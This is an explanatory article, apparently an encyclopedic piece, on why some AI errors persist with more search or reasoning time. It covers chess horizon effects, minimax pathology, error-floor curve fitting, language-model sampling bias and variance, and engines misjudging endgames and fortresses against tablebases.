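# Errors that persist when an AI system is given more search or reasoning time

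## What counts as more search, and when does an error count as persistent?

Search is the computation an AI system uses to generate and compare options when it is run, without changing its trained model. A chess engine searches when it plays out possible continuations before choosing a move. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, searches when it writes twenty answers to one question and returns the best, or when it writes several pages of working before giving an answer. The search budget is the amount of this computation allowed. Chess programmers measure it in plies (a ply is one move by one player), Go programmers in visits (roughly, positions examined), and users of language models in sampled answers or in tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes).

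An AI system usually makes fewer mistakes when it is given more search or reasoning time. Some mistakes disappear with a small increase, others survive a thousandfold increase, and a few become more common. Sorting them requires a clear idea of what search does and what counts as a persistent error.

Training a model further, or replacing it with a larger one, does not count as more search. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. They define test-time learning as changing the model's state, whereas test-time scaling uses extra computation for search, checking or tools and typically leaves no lasting change. They add that some systems do both. The distinction matters because search without outside help is limited to the knowledge the model gained in training.

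### Proposing, judging, combining

Search requires a way to propose options, a way to judge them, and a rule for combining the judgements into a choice.

Proposing moves is easy in chess because the rules determine which are legal, about 30 in a typical position. Judging positions is harder. Unless the game is over, a program needs an evaluation, which is an estimate of how good a position is, made without looking further ahead. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, sketched one that a beginner could compute by hand. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. Shannon described the two small coefficients as a rough estimate and thought that probably any chess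 principle has counterexamples. Modern engines replace this sum with a neural network, but its output is still an estimate. They combine evaluations using minimax, which the next part works through.

Go programs use a neural network both to propose moves and to judge positions. The network gives each legal move a prior, which is a probability assigned before any search, and gives the position an evaluation, usually a chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree, adding one position at a time. Each time, the program starts at the current position and follows moves that have a high prior or good results so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the evaluation to a running average for every move along the path. When the search budget runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

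The simplest way to search with a language model is to sample many answers and return the best one, as judged by a verifier, such as a test suite for computer code, or by a vote among the answers. In a single long chain of reasoning, the model proposes, judges and selects in one stream of text: it tries an approach, comments on it, perhaps goes back, and eventually settles on an answer. Because the same network proposes and judges, a misconception can affect both steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats repeated sampling, longer deliberation, tree search over partial solutions and verification as separate mechanisms, and cautions that their returns to extra computation can differ a great deal.

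### A two-ply tree with one wrong leaf

Minimax chooses a move by assuming that each side picks its best option. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program stops at this depth of two plies. It evaluates the nine resulting positions, the leaves of the tree, from White's point of view. The leaf values here are invented, but they give the same three minima as the example in Shannon's paper.

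| White's move | Evaluations after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | +3, −7, +5 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +2 | −6 |

Black wants the number low, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White wants it high, so White chooses the move with the highest minimum, which is A at +1. A deeper search alternates between minimum and maximum in the same way, passing values up from the last ply to the first. Real engines use alpha–beta pruning, which saves a lot of computation by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

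If the evaluation gets one leaf wrong, scoring the −7 position after move B as +4, the minimum of that row becomes +3. Move B now scores higher than move A, so the program plays it. Black replies with the move that leads to the misjudged position, and White is down seven points, nearly a queen, when a small advantage was available.

Most single errors in this tree do no harm. If the evaluation puts the +6 after move A at +9, the choice of move stays the same, and so it does with any error in the leaves worth +3 or +5 after move B. Only four of the nine leaves can change the choice on their own: the −7, if the program overrates it, and the three leaves under move A, if the program underrates one of them badly enough. A search can therefore play well with a fairly inaccurate evaluation, as long as the errors don't change which move it chooses.

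Whether one more ply would have saved White depends on why the leaf was wrong. Shannon pointed out that a program that stops in the middle of a queen exchange scores the position as a queen ahead, although the opponent is about to recapture. Searching one ply further includes the recapture and corrects the error. But if the evaluation misjudges that whole kind of position, the leaves one ply deeper are of the same kind and get the same wrong score.

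### Error as a curve

Whether an error persists is a question about a series of measurements. Fix the system and the set of test positions or questions, vary the budget, and plot the error rate. A common summary of such plots is

error(C) = floor + A/C^a

where C is the budget, the floor is the error rate that the curve approaches as the budget grows without limit, A sets how much error search can remove, and the exponent a sets how fast it goes. Doubling the budget divides the removable part by 2^a. The error rates below, in percent, are invented.

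| Curve | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (floor 0, A = 40, a = 0.5) | 40.0 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Slowly falling (floor 0, A = 40, a = 0.05) | 40.0 | 35.7 | 31.8 | 28.3 | 25.2 |
| Level (floor 38, A = 2, a = 0.5) | 40.0 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| Rising (floor 60, A = −20, a = 0.25) | 40.0 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 56.4 | 58.0 |

On the falling curve, quadrupling the search halves the error. On the slowly falling curve, halving the error takes 2^20 times as much search, or about a million times. This curve's floor is zero, so the error approaches zero as search increases, but too slowly to notice on an ordinary computer. The rising curve needs a negative A, which makes its "floor" a ceiling that the error climbs towards.

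A persistent error is a mistake whose rate stays nearly level across a stated range of budgets. The claim has to include the range because an error rate can be level from 100 to 10,000 visits and fall after that, and a curve that looks flat over one doubling of the budget may slope over ten doublings.

A claim about the floor goes further because it concerns budgets that nobody has tried. If we measure the slowly falling curve only at budgets of 1, 10 and 100, a second curve with a floor of 20%, A = 20 and an exponent near 0.107 matches it at the first two budgets and differs by about half a percentage point at the third. A test with 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so we could not use it to distinguish a floor of 20% from no floor.

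*A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) shows that this problem is general. The paper collects 117 published curves of error against resources such as model size, training computation and response time. It then fits the formula to simulated curves that have a true floor of exactly zero and are measured at about as many points as the published ones. The fits still produced a floor, which accounted for between 1% and 98% of the error, depending on the curve's shape. Ignatov compares the floor to a cure rate in medicine. When a trial ends after a few years, researchers cannot distinguish patients who will never relapse from those who have not relapsed yet. A fitted floor deserves less trust than a level stretch of curve because it is extrapolated rather than observed.

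### What an average hides

An error rate is an average over many items, so it can fall even if some of those items never improve. Suppose a language model attempts ten questions, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. For each of the first nine questions, every attempt has a 50% chance of being correct, but the model never answers the tenth correctly. The expected failure rate is 55% with one attempt per question, 13% with five, and 10.1% with ten. The tenth question contributes 10 percentage points to each of these rates, and more attempts will not reduce that.

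If an item has success probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially for any p above zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested small language models on 128 mathematics problems and found this exponential decline on each problem, but a much slower decline, a power law like A/C^a, in the average across problems. A few problems with tiny success rates cause the difference, because they are what remains in the average at large k, after the easier problems have been solved. They proved that the average follows a power law if the distribution of success rates follows one near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link. The exponent a can therefore describe the mix of problems in a test even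 though no single problem follows the power law.

If the tenth question had a success rate of one in a thousand instead of zero, it would still fail nine times in ten after a hundred attempts, so the two cases would be hard to distinguish with that budget. Ignatov found that a second attempt at the same items brought only 4 to 9% of the benefit of the first, measured by the logarithm of the error, because the items still unsolved are mostly the hard ones.

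*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that interpret images, varying the model's size and the amount of image detail it received. These budgets differ from search, so the result is an analogy. More than half of the fitted error floors were practically zero. But when the study followed individual questions through each series of models, 30.7% of these histories had an average accuracy below 20%. In this low-accuracy group, the probability given to the correct option rose by 0.014 between the smallest and largest budgets, compared with 0.239 in the middle group. Some of that difference comes from the sorting, since a question with a low average over all budgets has had little room to improve. The group's small average rise also combines gains and losses that partly cancel, as 32.1% of its histories gained more than 0.05 and 27.8% lost more than 0.05.

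### Systematic and random error

A language model asked the same question a hundred times may give the right answer sixty times and various wrong answers the rest of the time, or it may give one particular wrong answer ninety times. The scattered mistakes are random error, which averaging or voting can reduce because it varies between attempts. The repeated mistake is systematic error. Averaging preserves it because it goes in the same direction each time.

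Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two parts separately, using the statistical identity

error = bias² + variance

in which bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, and variance is the scatter around that average. They drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to every question in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and averaged the answers' probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, as theory predicts, and the bias did not move. With groups of size E, the error is bias² + variance/E. This is the error curve again, with an exponent of 1 and the squared bias as its floor. If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance 0.16 (invented figures), one answer has an error of 0.20, an average of sixteen has 0.05, and no number of further answers gets below 0.04.

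Go programs also average the network's evaluations over positions in the search tree. Mistakes partly cancel when the network overrates some positions and underrates others, but if it overrates every position of a certain kind, the full error remains in the average.

A systematic error does not always persist with more search. A chess engine that stops searching halfway through a queen exchange makes the same mistake on every run, so the error is systematic, but searching one ply deeper corrects it. Search that reaches new information may therefore correct a systematic error that averaging repeated runs would not.

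### Unlimited and affordable budgets

No error in chess would persist with an unlimited search budget. The game is finite because its drawing rules eventually end every line of play, and the rules determine the result at the end. A program that searched every line to its end would therefore not have to rely on evaluations that could be wrong. Shannon estimated that, with about 30 legal moves per position and games of about 40 moves by each side, there are some 10^120 lines, and that a machine examining a million of them per second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. Without pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 30, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only two plies deeper in the same time.

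Repeated sampling is also guaranteed to find a correct answer eventually, as long as each attempt has some chance of producing one and a perfect checker can recognize it. But the number of attempts needed can again be impractical. If each attempt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct, it takes about 700 billion attempts to have a 50% chance of success. A single long chain of reasoning doesn't have even this guarantee, since the model may never return to its wrong step. The claim that a program makes some mistake "no matter how much" it searches is therefore best read as "with any practical amount of search".

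Unlimited search has already been done for chess positions with few pieces. The exact result of each one is stored in a database called a tablebase. Its builders start from all the checkmates and work backwards, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The positions left unmarked are draws. Tables for up to seven pieces have been complete since 2018, and the seven-piece set covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes. Eight pieces allow nearly a hundred times as many positions. *Op1*, a partial eight-piece table on the free chess site Lichess, takes up 63 tebibytes and covers only 1.3% of them, but it includes about half of those that arise in actual games. Lichess describes the full set as "not on the horizon". The partial table shows that White was winning in a position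 from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, which the players drew. The win is tricky to find even with an engine's help.

For positions in the tables, a researcher can compare an engine's evaluation with the exact result and count the errors at each search budget. For other positions, researchers usually compare the evaluation with a longer search by a strong engine, which may make the same error.

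## Does looking further ahead cure a game program's mistakes?

A chess program that looks a fixed number of plies ahead has no information about what happens one ply later. This can cause what Hans Berliner called a horizon effect, a mistake that a program makes because the decisive event lies just beyond the depth searched. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traces it to an interaction between the evaluation and the rule for stopping the search. The program compares positions at the point where it stops, so it picks moves that make the position look good at that point.

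### Losing six points to save three

Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) works through a position in which a black pawn attacks a white bishop near the edge of the board. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then Black pushes a second pawn to c4 and traps it. White will lose the bishop whatever happens.

Suppose the program searches three plies and then checks for captures. If the bishop retreats, Black's pawn push comes at ply two, and the capture check after ply three finds the loss. So the program looks at other moves and finds a pawn advance to e5 that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, and the search stops. No black capture wins the bishop at that point, because Black still needs the quiet pawn push to trap it. The program scores the line as one pawn lost and the bishop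 safe, and plays the pawn advance.

After Black takes the pawn, the program searches three plies again and finds the bishop still in trouble. This time it can delay the loss by taking a black bishop with a rook. Black recaptures, White's bishop retreats, and the search again stops too early. By Shannon's values, the program has now given up one point for the pawn and two for exchanging a rook for a bishop, and it will still lose the trapped bishop for three more. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a clear lead into a hopeless position.

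Searching two plies deeper fixes this case. A five-ply search includes the pawn push after the first delay, so the program finds that giving up the pawn achieves nothing. It could still push the bishop's loss beyond its search depth by playing both delays before the retreat, which takes exactly five plies, but the two delays together give up three points, as much as the bishop is worth. If White had a second pawn to give up instead of the rook exchange, the two delays would lose only two points, and the five-ply program would make the same mistake as the three-ply one.

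Each delay and its forced reply take up two plies, so searching deeper only raises the number of delays needed to hide a loss. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives a position in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal and Black cannot save it. Black can block with a pawn, White takes the pawn, and Black blocks with another. Four pawn blocks and four captures fill eight plies, so a program that searches eight plies can still score the queen as saved for the loss of four pawns. Since a queen is worth nine pawns, this line scores better than losing the queen at once, but Black still loses the queen when the pawns run out.

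Home chess computers made such mistakes in real games. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 magazine article, showed a position that Black wins easily by letting a doomed rook go. Many programs of the time instead gave up four pawns in a row to block the attacking bishop, and only drew. Friedel also exploited the effect himself. In a lost endgame against a popular machine, he left a trapped knight uncaptured, and the machine kept giving up pawns to rescue it until the position was a draw. Deeper search has eliminated the mistake in the rook example. A present-day engine finds a forced mate within a second or two, and the engine on Friedel's web page still won when he cut its time to a thousandth of a second per move.

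Berliner also described a reverse form, in which the program takes a small gain within its horizon and misses a larger one beyond it. In one endgame, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it. White must then give mate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White had first made two quiet bishop moves, which Black could not prevent, the pawn would have become a queen.

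### Better places to stop

A program can try to avoid stopping its search at a bad moment by using quiescence search, which Berliner's example already includes in a simple form. At every leaf of the ordinary search, the program first evaluates the position as it stands. The side to move can accept this score instead of capturing anything. The program then tries each capture, each recapture and so on until no captures remain, and passes the scores back up by minimax.

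Suppose White's last move in the ordinary search was to take a defended knight with the queen. A count of the pieces' values puts White three points ahead. In the quiescence search, Black can make no capture and stay three points down, or take the queen and be six points up. Black takes the queen, so the leaf scores −6 for White instead of +3. The extra search stays fairly small because most positions offer few captures and each capture removes a piece.

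This handles interrupted exchanges but not quiet threats, such as the pawn push that traps the bishop. Marsland named forks and threats of mate as the main gaps. Programs can add checks and pawn moves near promotion to the list, but each addition enlarges the search at every leaf, where programs already do most of their work. Marsland also said that no theory existed for choosing which moves to include.

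Search extensions instead add plies to one line and leave the rest of the tree unchanged. Whenever Richard Greenblatt's 1967 chess program found a new best line, it searched that line two plies further to see whether the advantage survived. In Berliner's position this exposes the first pawn sacrifice, because the two extra plies include the push to c4. But a two-ply extension catches only threats that take one move to carry out. Berliner remarked that hardly anyone noticed this limitation, because the programs of the day were too weak for two-move threats to be their main problem. A common later rule adds a ply after each check, so that a string of checks cannot use up the search.

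Hans Berliner concluded that searching deeper is not an adequate remedy. He argued that the standard design had reached its limits, since chess programs had barely improved between 1968 and 1973. His own program, CAPS-II, used chess knowledge to pick a few moves in each position and regularly looked ten plies ahead, while the best programs managed about five. It solved some long combinations, but it failed on others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it did not play a good complete game.

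Berliner was right that the same kind of mistake can return at any depth, but the following fifteen years showed that he had greatly overestimated how often it would matter once programs searched far enough. In a play-off for the 1980 computer world championship, Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, convincingly beat the more selective program Chaos. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. Belle reached a US master rating in 1983, and Deep Thought, another hardware-based machine, passed a rating of 2500 in 1989. Berliner's own later program, Hitech, also relied on special chips to generate moves.

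### Games in which depth makes play worse

Berliner complained that searching deeper does not cure every mistake. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that in some games, searching deeper with minimax even leads to worse moves, an effect now called minimax pathology.

A small model shows how. Every position offers exactly two moves, every game ends in a win for one side, and chance decides the result at each leaf independently. Let k be the share of positions that are lost for the player to move. Such a player is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, who moves next. If the share is to be the same at every level of the tree, then

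k = (1 − k)²

which gives k = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

Now suppose the evaluation misjudges 10% of the leaves, independently and equally often in both directions. One ply above the leaves, minimax calls a position lost if the evaluation calls both successors won for the opponent. There are three cases.

| Position one ply above the leaves | Share of positions | How minimax gets it wrong | Chance of error |
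|---|---|---|---|
| Lost: both moves lose | 38.2% | The evaluation misjudges at least one successor | 19% |
| Won by one move only | 47.2% | The evaluation misjudges the winning move and gets the other right | 9% |
| Won by either move | 14.6% | The evaluation misjudges both | 1% |

Weighting each chance by its share gives an error of 0.382 × 0.19 + 0.472 × 0.09 + 0.146 × 0.01, or about 11.7%, so the judgement is slightly worse with the search than with the evaluation alone. Repeating the calculation gives an error of 14.1% after two plies, 19.3% after four and 32.2% after eight.

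Most of the damage comes from lost positions. To recognize one, the program has to judge both successors correctly, and if it mistakes either for a winning move, it misjudges the position. Errors in the evaluation also cause it to call 40.6% of the leaves lost instead of 38.2%. Each ply moves that share further from 38.2%, alternately below and above, until the program rates nearly every position on a level the same and has no basis for preferring one move to another.

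Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper can lower a program's success rate towards that of random play. In his trees, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones. For almost every pattern of independent evaluation errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the probability of choosing correctly approaches m/(m + n), the success rate of random play, as the search deepens. He illustrated this with one correct and one wrong move and five different evaluation functions, and the success rate fell towards 50% with each. The result holds only while the search stops short of the end of the game.

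### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau noted that chess and checkers did not seem to behave this way. He suspected that most game trees have a pathological tendency but that other factors override it. The model's assumptions suggest what those factors are.

The first unrealistic assumption is that neighbouring positions have unrelated results. In chess, a player who is a rook ahead is usually still winning after most sensible moves. According to *Research Re* (2024), minimax works well only if the values of a position and its successors are strongly correlated. Suppose that both moves in the two-move tree always lead to the same result, with half the positions lost for the player to move, and keep the 10% error at the leaves. The error is still 10% after one ply, but it falls to 2.8% after two. The successors now act as repeated measurements of the same result, so their random errors partly cancel.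 Chess lies somewhere between unrelated results and this extreme case, in which no choice of move would matter.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but an engine that misjudges one position may well misjudge others similar enough to have the same result. In a fortress, for example, an engine can overrate every position it reaches for dozens of plies, and looking at more of them does not help.

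The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a different explanation, which was that real games can end early. A blunder in chess may allow mate in three while other lines go on for fifty moves. Deeper search finds some of these early endings, and there the program no longer has to rely on an estimate. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this idea by running the same program with two evaluation functions, one that recognized wins only at the bottom level of the tree and one that recognized them at various levels. Searching deeper made play worse only with the first function. Because the experiment changed only what the program could recognize, it directly supports Pearl's explanation, but it does not show that chess avoids the problem for this reason rather than because its positions are related.

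Estimates also tend to improve as a game goes on. An attack that is hard to assess now may show up ten plies later as an extra rook, which even Shannon's simple count can detect. In the model with unrelated leaves, small errors grow by about 24% per ply on average, so the evaluation's own error rate would have to fall by about a fifth with every ply to offset this. That seems unlikely over a long series of quiet moves, but more plausible when pieces are coming off the board, or when the evaluation makes most of its mistakes in close positions and few when one side is a queen ahead. Nau's proof assumes the same distribution of errors for all lost positions, however lopsided.

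More search can still worsen a program's results if the program makes the wrong assumption about its opponent. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, also plays odds games, starting without one of its pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that when Leela gave queen odds to a fixed opponent, its win rate peaked at 35.25% at 800 visits per move, then fell to 25.40% with more visits. The best number of visits was around 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. With more visits, Leela's choices became more like those of an ordinary top engine, which looks for the best move against a strong reply. A player who is a queen down needs the opponent to make mistakes, and the soundest move is not always the one most likely to cause them.

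### Counting mistakes against tablebases

Haque's 2021 University of Alberta thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to count Leela's mistakes in positions where at least two moves lead to different results. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that won more slowly still counted as correct.

The test covered about 20.6 million positions with four pieces, counting the kings. Haque used a strong network, rated 3062 in games against other versions of itself, and a weak one from early in training, rated 1717. The table gives the number of wrong moves at each search budget.

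| Network and ending | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, all six four-piece endings | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |
| Strong, pawn against pawn | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Strong, pawn against rook | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| Strong, pawn against queen | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Strong, queen against rook | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Strong, queen against queen | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
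| Strong, rook against rook | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, all six four-piece endings | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 |

The first 400 visits of search removed more than 98% of the strong network's mistakes, and each further doubling of visits cut the remainder by a factor of almost three. The weak network's mistakes fell by only about a third with each doubling. Fitting the previous section's error curve to the three searched budgets, with a floor of zero, gives an exponent of about 1.5 for the strong network and 0.55 for the weak one. So better training reduced mistakes before search and also made additional search more effective. The strong network made fewer mistakes without any search than the weak one did with 1,600 visits. We can't tell from three budgets within a factor of four whether either curve has a floor.

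Adding a fifth piece made the endings much harder. For king, queen and rook against king and queen, Haque took a random 1% sample, which left 830,716 usable positions. The strong network chose a wrong move in 1.857% of them without search, 0.086% with 400 visits, 0.052% with 800 and 0.028% with 1,600. With 1,600 visits, the error rate was still more than sixty times the rate for four pieces.

Most of the mistakes that remained after search were in positions where the win, or the punishment for a losing move, was many plies away. Haque grouped positions by how many plies the win takes or, in a drawn position, how many the opponent needs to punish a losing move. Without search, the strong network sometimes erred even when this number was small. Haque, Husna and colleagues reported in a 2024 talk, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, that even a small search removed all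 the errors at depths below 35 plies. Some errors remained above that depth, but the error rate did not rise in any simple way with distance. In the longest win of the five-piece ending, which takes 131 plies, Leela picked a winning move both with and without search.

One pawn ending in the thesis resembles a horizon effect inside Monte Carlo tree search. The winning move is a pawn advance, after which both sides promote and White wins Black's new queen with a series of checks. Leela's network rated the early positions in this line as close to a draw, and with up to 1,600 visits Leela chose a king move that only draws. At about 2,200 visits, the search reached positions about fifteen plies ahead that the network rated above 0.99, where 1 is a certain win. From 2,700 visits on, Leela played the right move. In another four-piece ending, it needed about 12,000 visits to find the right move.

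In one five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 visits, a drawing move with 37 to 80,187 visits, and a winning move again with more. Haque called this a local pathology because deeper search gave a wrong answer where shallower search had given a right one. Someone who tested the position only at 400, 800 and 1,600 visits would record a persistent error and could not know that it would disappear at about fifty times the largest of those budgets.

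Stockfish, the strongest alpha–beta chess engine, has been tested in less detail. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela on endings of three to five pieces, with both engines set to a rating of 2850. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the winning positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. On four groups of four-piece positions chosen because the engines differed most, Stockfish made 73,411 mistakes and Leela 29,636. A search of 400 positions sharply reduced both figures, but Leela still made fewer mistakes. These results are weak evidence about Stockfish in normal use, because its small, fast network is designed for searches of millions of positions.

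Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) lists a test of Stockfish on 6,554 positions with known forced mates. A development version from October 2025, allowed to search a million positions for each, found a mate in 3,337 of them, or 51%. Missing a mate is a milder failure than Haque's mistakes, since the engine may still play a winning move. A proposed code change raised the number of mates found to 3,437 and helped in fast games, where the new version won 34,960 and lost 34,471 against the old. In slower games it won 19,423 and lost 19,519, so the benefit disappeared when both versions had more time to search.

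Exact endgame knowledge now adds little to Stockfish's results. Uski (2025), in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, reported a 50,000-game match that measured the effect of six-piece tablebases on Stockfish 17.1. The score was 49.82% to 50.18%. Another user suggested that some of the starting positions may have been too one-sided for the tablebases to matter. But if Stockfish often spoiled won or drawn endings with six pieces or fewer, the effect would probably have been visible over this many games.

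More search helps much less in Go endgames. Haque, Husna and their colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on late positions made up of small independent areas. Mathematicians can calculate the exact value of each area and use those values to find the best move on the whole board. The group repeatedly doubled the search, from 100 visits to more than 100,000, but the gains were small and inconsistent, and many problems remained unsolved. In one position, only one move wins. The network gave that move a prior probability of 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Even when the group extended the search to 200,000 visits, KataGo kept switching between the three losing moves and never chose the winning one. It estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 34%, although correct play guarantees a win.

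## Why do chess engines keep calling a fortress a win?

Chess engines misjudge some positions even when given extra search, as KataGo did with the Go endings it lost. The best known of these positions are fortresses, in which one side has a large material advantage but cannot win.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Each side has a king and three pawns, and each white pawn directly faces a black one, so no pawn can advance. White also has a bishop. Bishops move diagonally, so they always stay on squares of one colour. White's bishop is on light squares and all three black pawns are on dark squares, so it can never attack them. White's king could attack them, but pawns protect two of them and Black's king stays close to the third. Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. If White traps the king and leaves Black with no legal move, the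 game ends in stalemate, which is also a draw. In another version, White has nine light-squared bishops, worth 27 points by Shannon's count, and still can't win.

The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a more elaborate case, which ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) discusses. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and so is 29 points ahead. But Black's king, queen and rooks are jammed among the pawns at the edge of the board. Only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares. White moves its king around on light squares, where no bishop can attack it. White's main possible mistakes are capturing a rook, which lets the other pieces out, and pushing the pawn that shuts in the black king.

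A game like this ends through the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. *Black and White* (Futility Closet, 2020) quotes Penrose as saying that human players understand this without needing to calculate. Fritz 13, an older commercial engine, put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 pawns ahead after searching 34 plies.

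The puzzle has a small number of different positions, although the Penrose Institute, which published it, blamed the three bishops for forcing a search too large for all the computers on Earth. The Institute may be right about the number of lines. But the bishops have 26 free dark squares, which gives 2,600 ways to place them, and the white king has at most 48 squares. Counting whose turn it is, quiet moves can reach at most about 250,000 positions. A laptop could cover them all by working backwards from the checkmates, as tablebase builders do.

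### The same surplus at every leaf

Suppose the bishops and the white king move back and forth for 34 plies. Black still has the extra queen, rooks and bishops at the end, so the evaluation scores the last position much like the first. Nearly every other line ends the same way unless White blunders, so minimax has only wrong scores to choose from.

If c is an error that all the leaves share, and v₁ to vₙ are their correct values, then

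minimax(v₁ + c, v₂ + c, …, vₙ + c) = minimax(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) + c

because adding c to every number raises the largest and the smallest by the same amount. The error arrives at the top of the tree at full size, however many plies lie in between. A horizon effect goes away once the search gets past the decisive event, but in a fortress there is no such event. A commenter in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* (2017) called alpha–beta search completely powerless in positions where nothing interesting can happen.

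The equation also explains why an engine can defend a fortress perfectly while scoring it as hopeless. Adding c to every move's score does not change which move scores best. Datta's newspaper column *CHESS#1244* says that any engine playing White in Penrose's position will find the right moves and draw, even while assessing the position as lost. ChessBase expected the same but had not checked whether very old engines might take a rook.

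The error does harm when one move leads into a fortress and another avoids it, because the engine then overrates only some of the positions at the end of its search. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) opens with an example from a 1970 game between A. Petrosian and Hazai. Black was losing and offered the queen, which Petrosian, playing White, took with a knight. Black recaptured, gave up a pawn to seal the last gap, and could no longer lose. White could have won by ignoring the queen and bringing the king and knight round to attack a weak pawn. Every leading engine of 2012 chose the same capture as Petrosian.

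A defending engine can make the opposite mistake and avoid a fortress that would save the game. ChessBase shows a composed position in which engines evaluate White as eight pawns behind. White can draw, but only by sacrificing more material to close the board. Engines playing White choose another move and lose.

### Level scores as a warning

After the capture in the Petrosian game, White has a queen against a bishop. Guid and Bratko had Rybka, one of the top engines of the time, search this position at every depth from 2 to 20 plies, and Black's score stayed between −6.80 and −6.74 pawns.

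They then ran Rybka and Houdini over the same depths on twelve positions that the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky identified as fortresses in his endgame manual. In all twelve, both engines' scores practically stopped changing beyond some depth, though Houdini's fluctuated slightly. In an elementary fortress from the same manual, Rybka's scores for its five best moves hardly changed after 9 plies, and by 20 plies all five were identical.

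In a large set of positions from real games, Guid and Bratko (2017), in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation*, found that an engine's scores tend to rise with depth when the position is won and fall when it is lost. A likely reason is that the winning side keeps making progress, so a deeper search reaches positions where it has captured another pawn or made a new queen. A score that stays at +7 as the search deepens by many plies is therefore suspicious.

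Their fortress detector uses this difference. The program searches to increasing depths and compares the scores. If several of the best moves share the same high score, and that score stays the same from some depth on, the position may be a fortress. Extra search does not correct the score, but it provides evidence that the score is wrong. The 2017 paper repeated the experiment with Stockfish 8 on a larger set of positions.

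A level curve can also have other causes. Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated engine of 2006, had trouble with the simple ending of king and rook against king. At search depths of 4 plies or more, it gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, unless it could find the checkmate, so it had no way to prefer a move that made progress. Guid and Bratko played 100 games from positions where White could force mate in 16 moves, and with a 10-ply search Rybka failed to win 19 of them within the fifty-move limit. With a 2-ply search, its scores still differed between positions, and it won every game from randomly chosen starting positions. A detector that relied on level scores alone would have flagged this win as a fortress. The 2012 test doesn't show how often that would happen, because Dvoretsky had already identified all twelve positions as fortresses.

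### A winning move that pruning hid

Another position in Dvoretsky's manual looks like a fortress, but White can break in by pushing a pawn from g3 to g4. Black can take this pawn in two ways, and White answers either capture by pushing a second pawn, giving up two of the last three pawns to get through.

Under its default settings, Rybka did not recommend g4 at any depth up to 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko set it to calculate an exact score for every legal move, it ranked g4 first at 17 plies.

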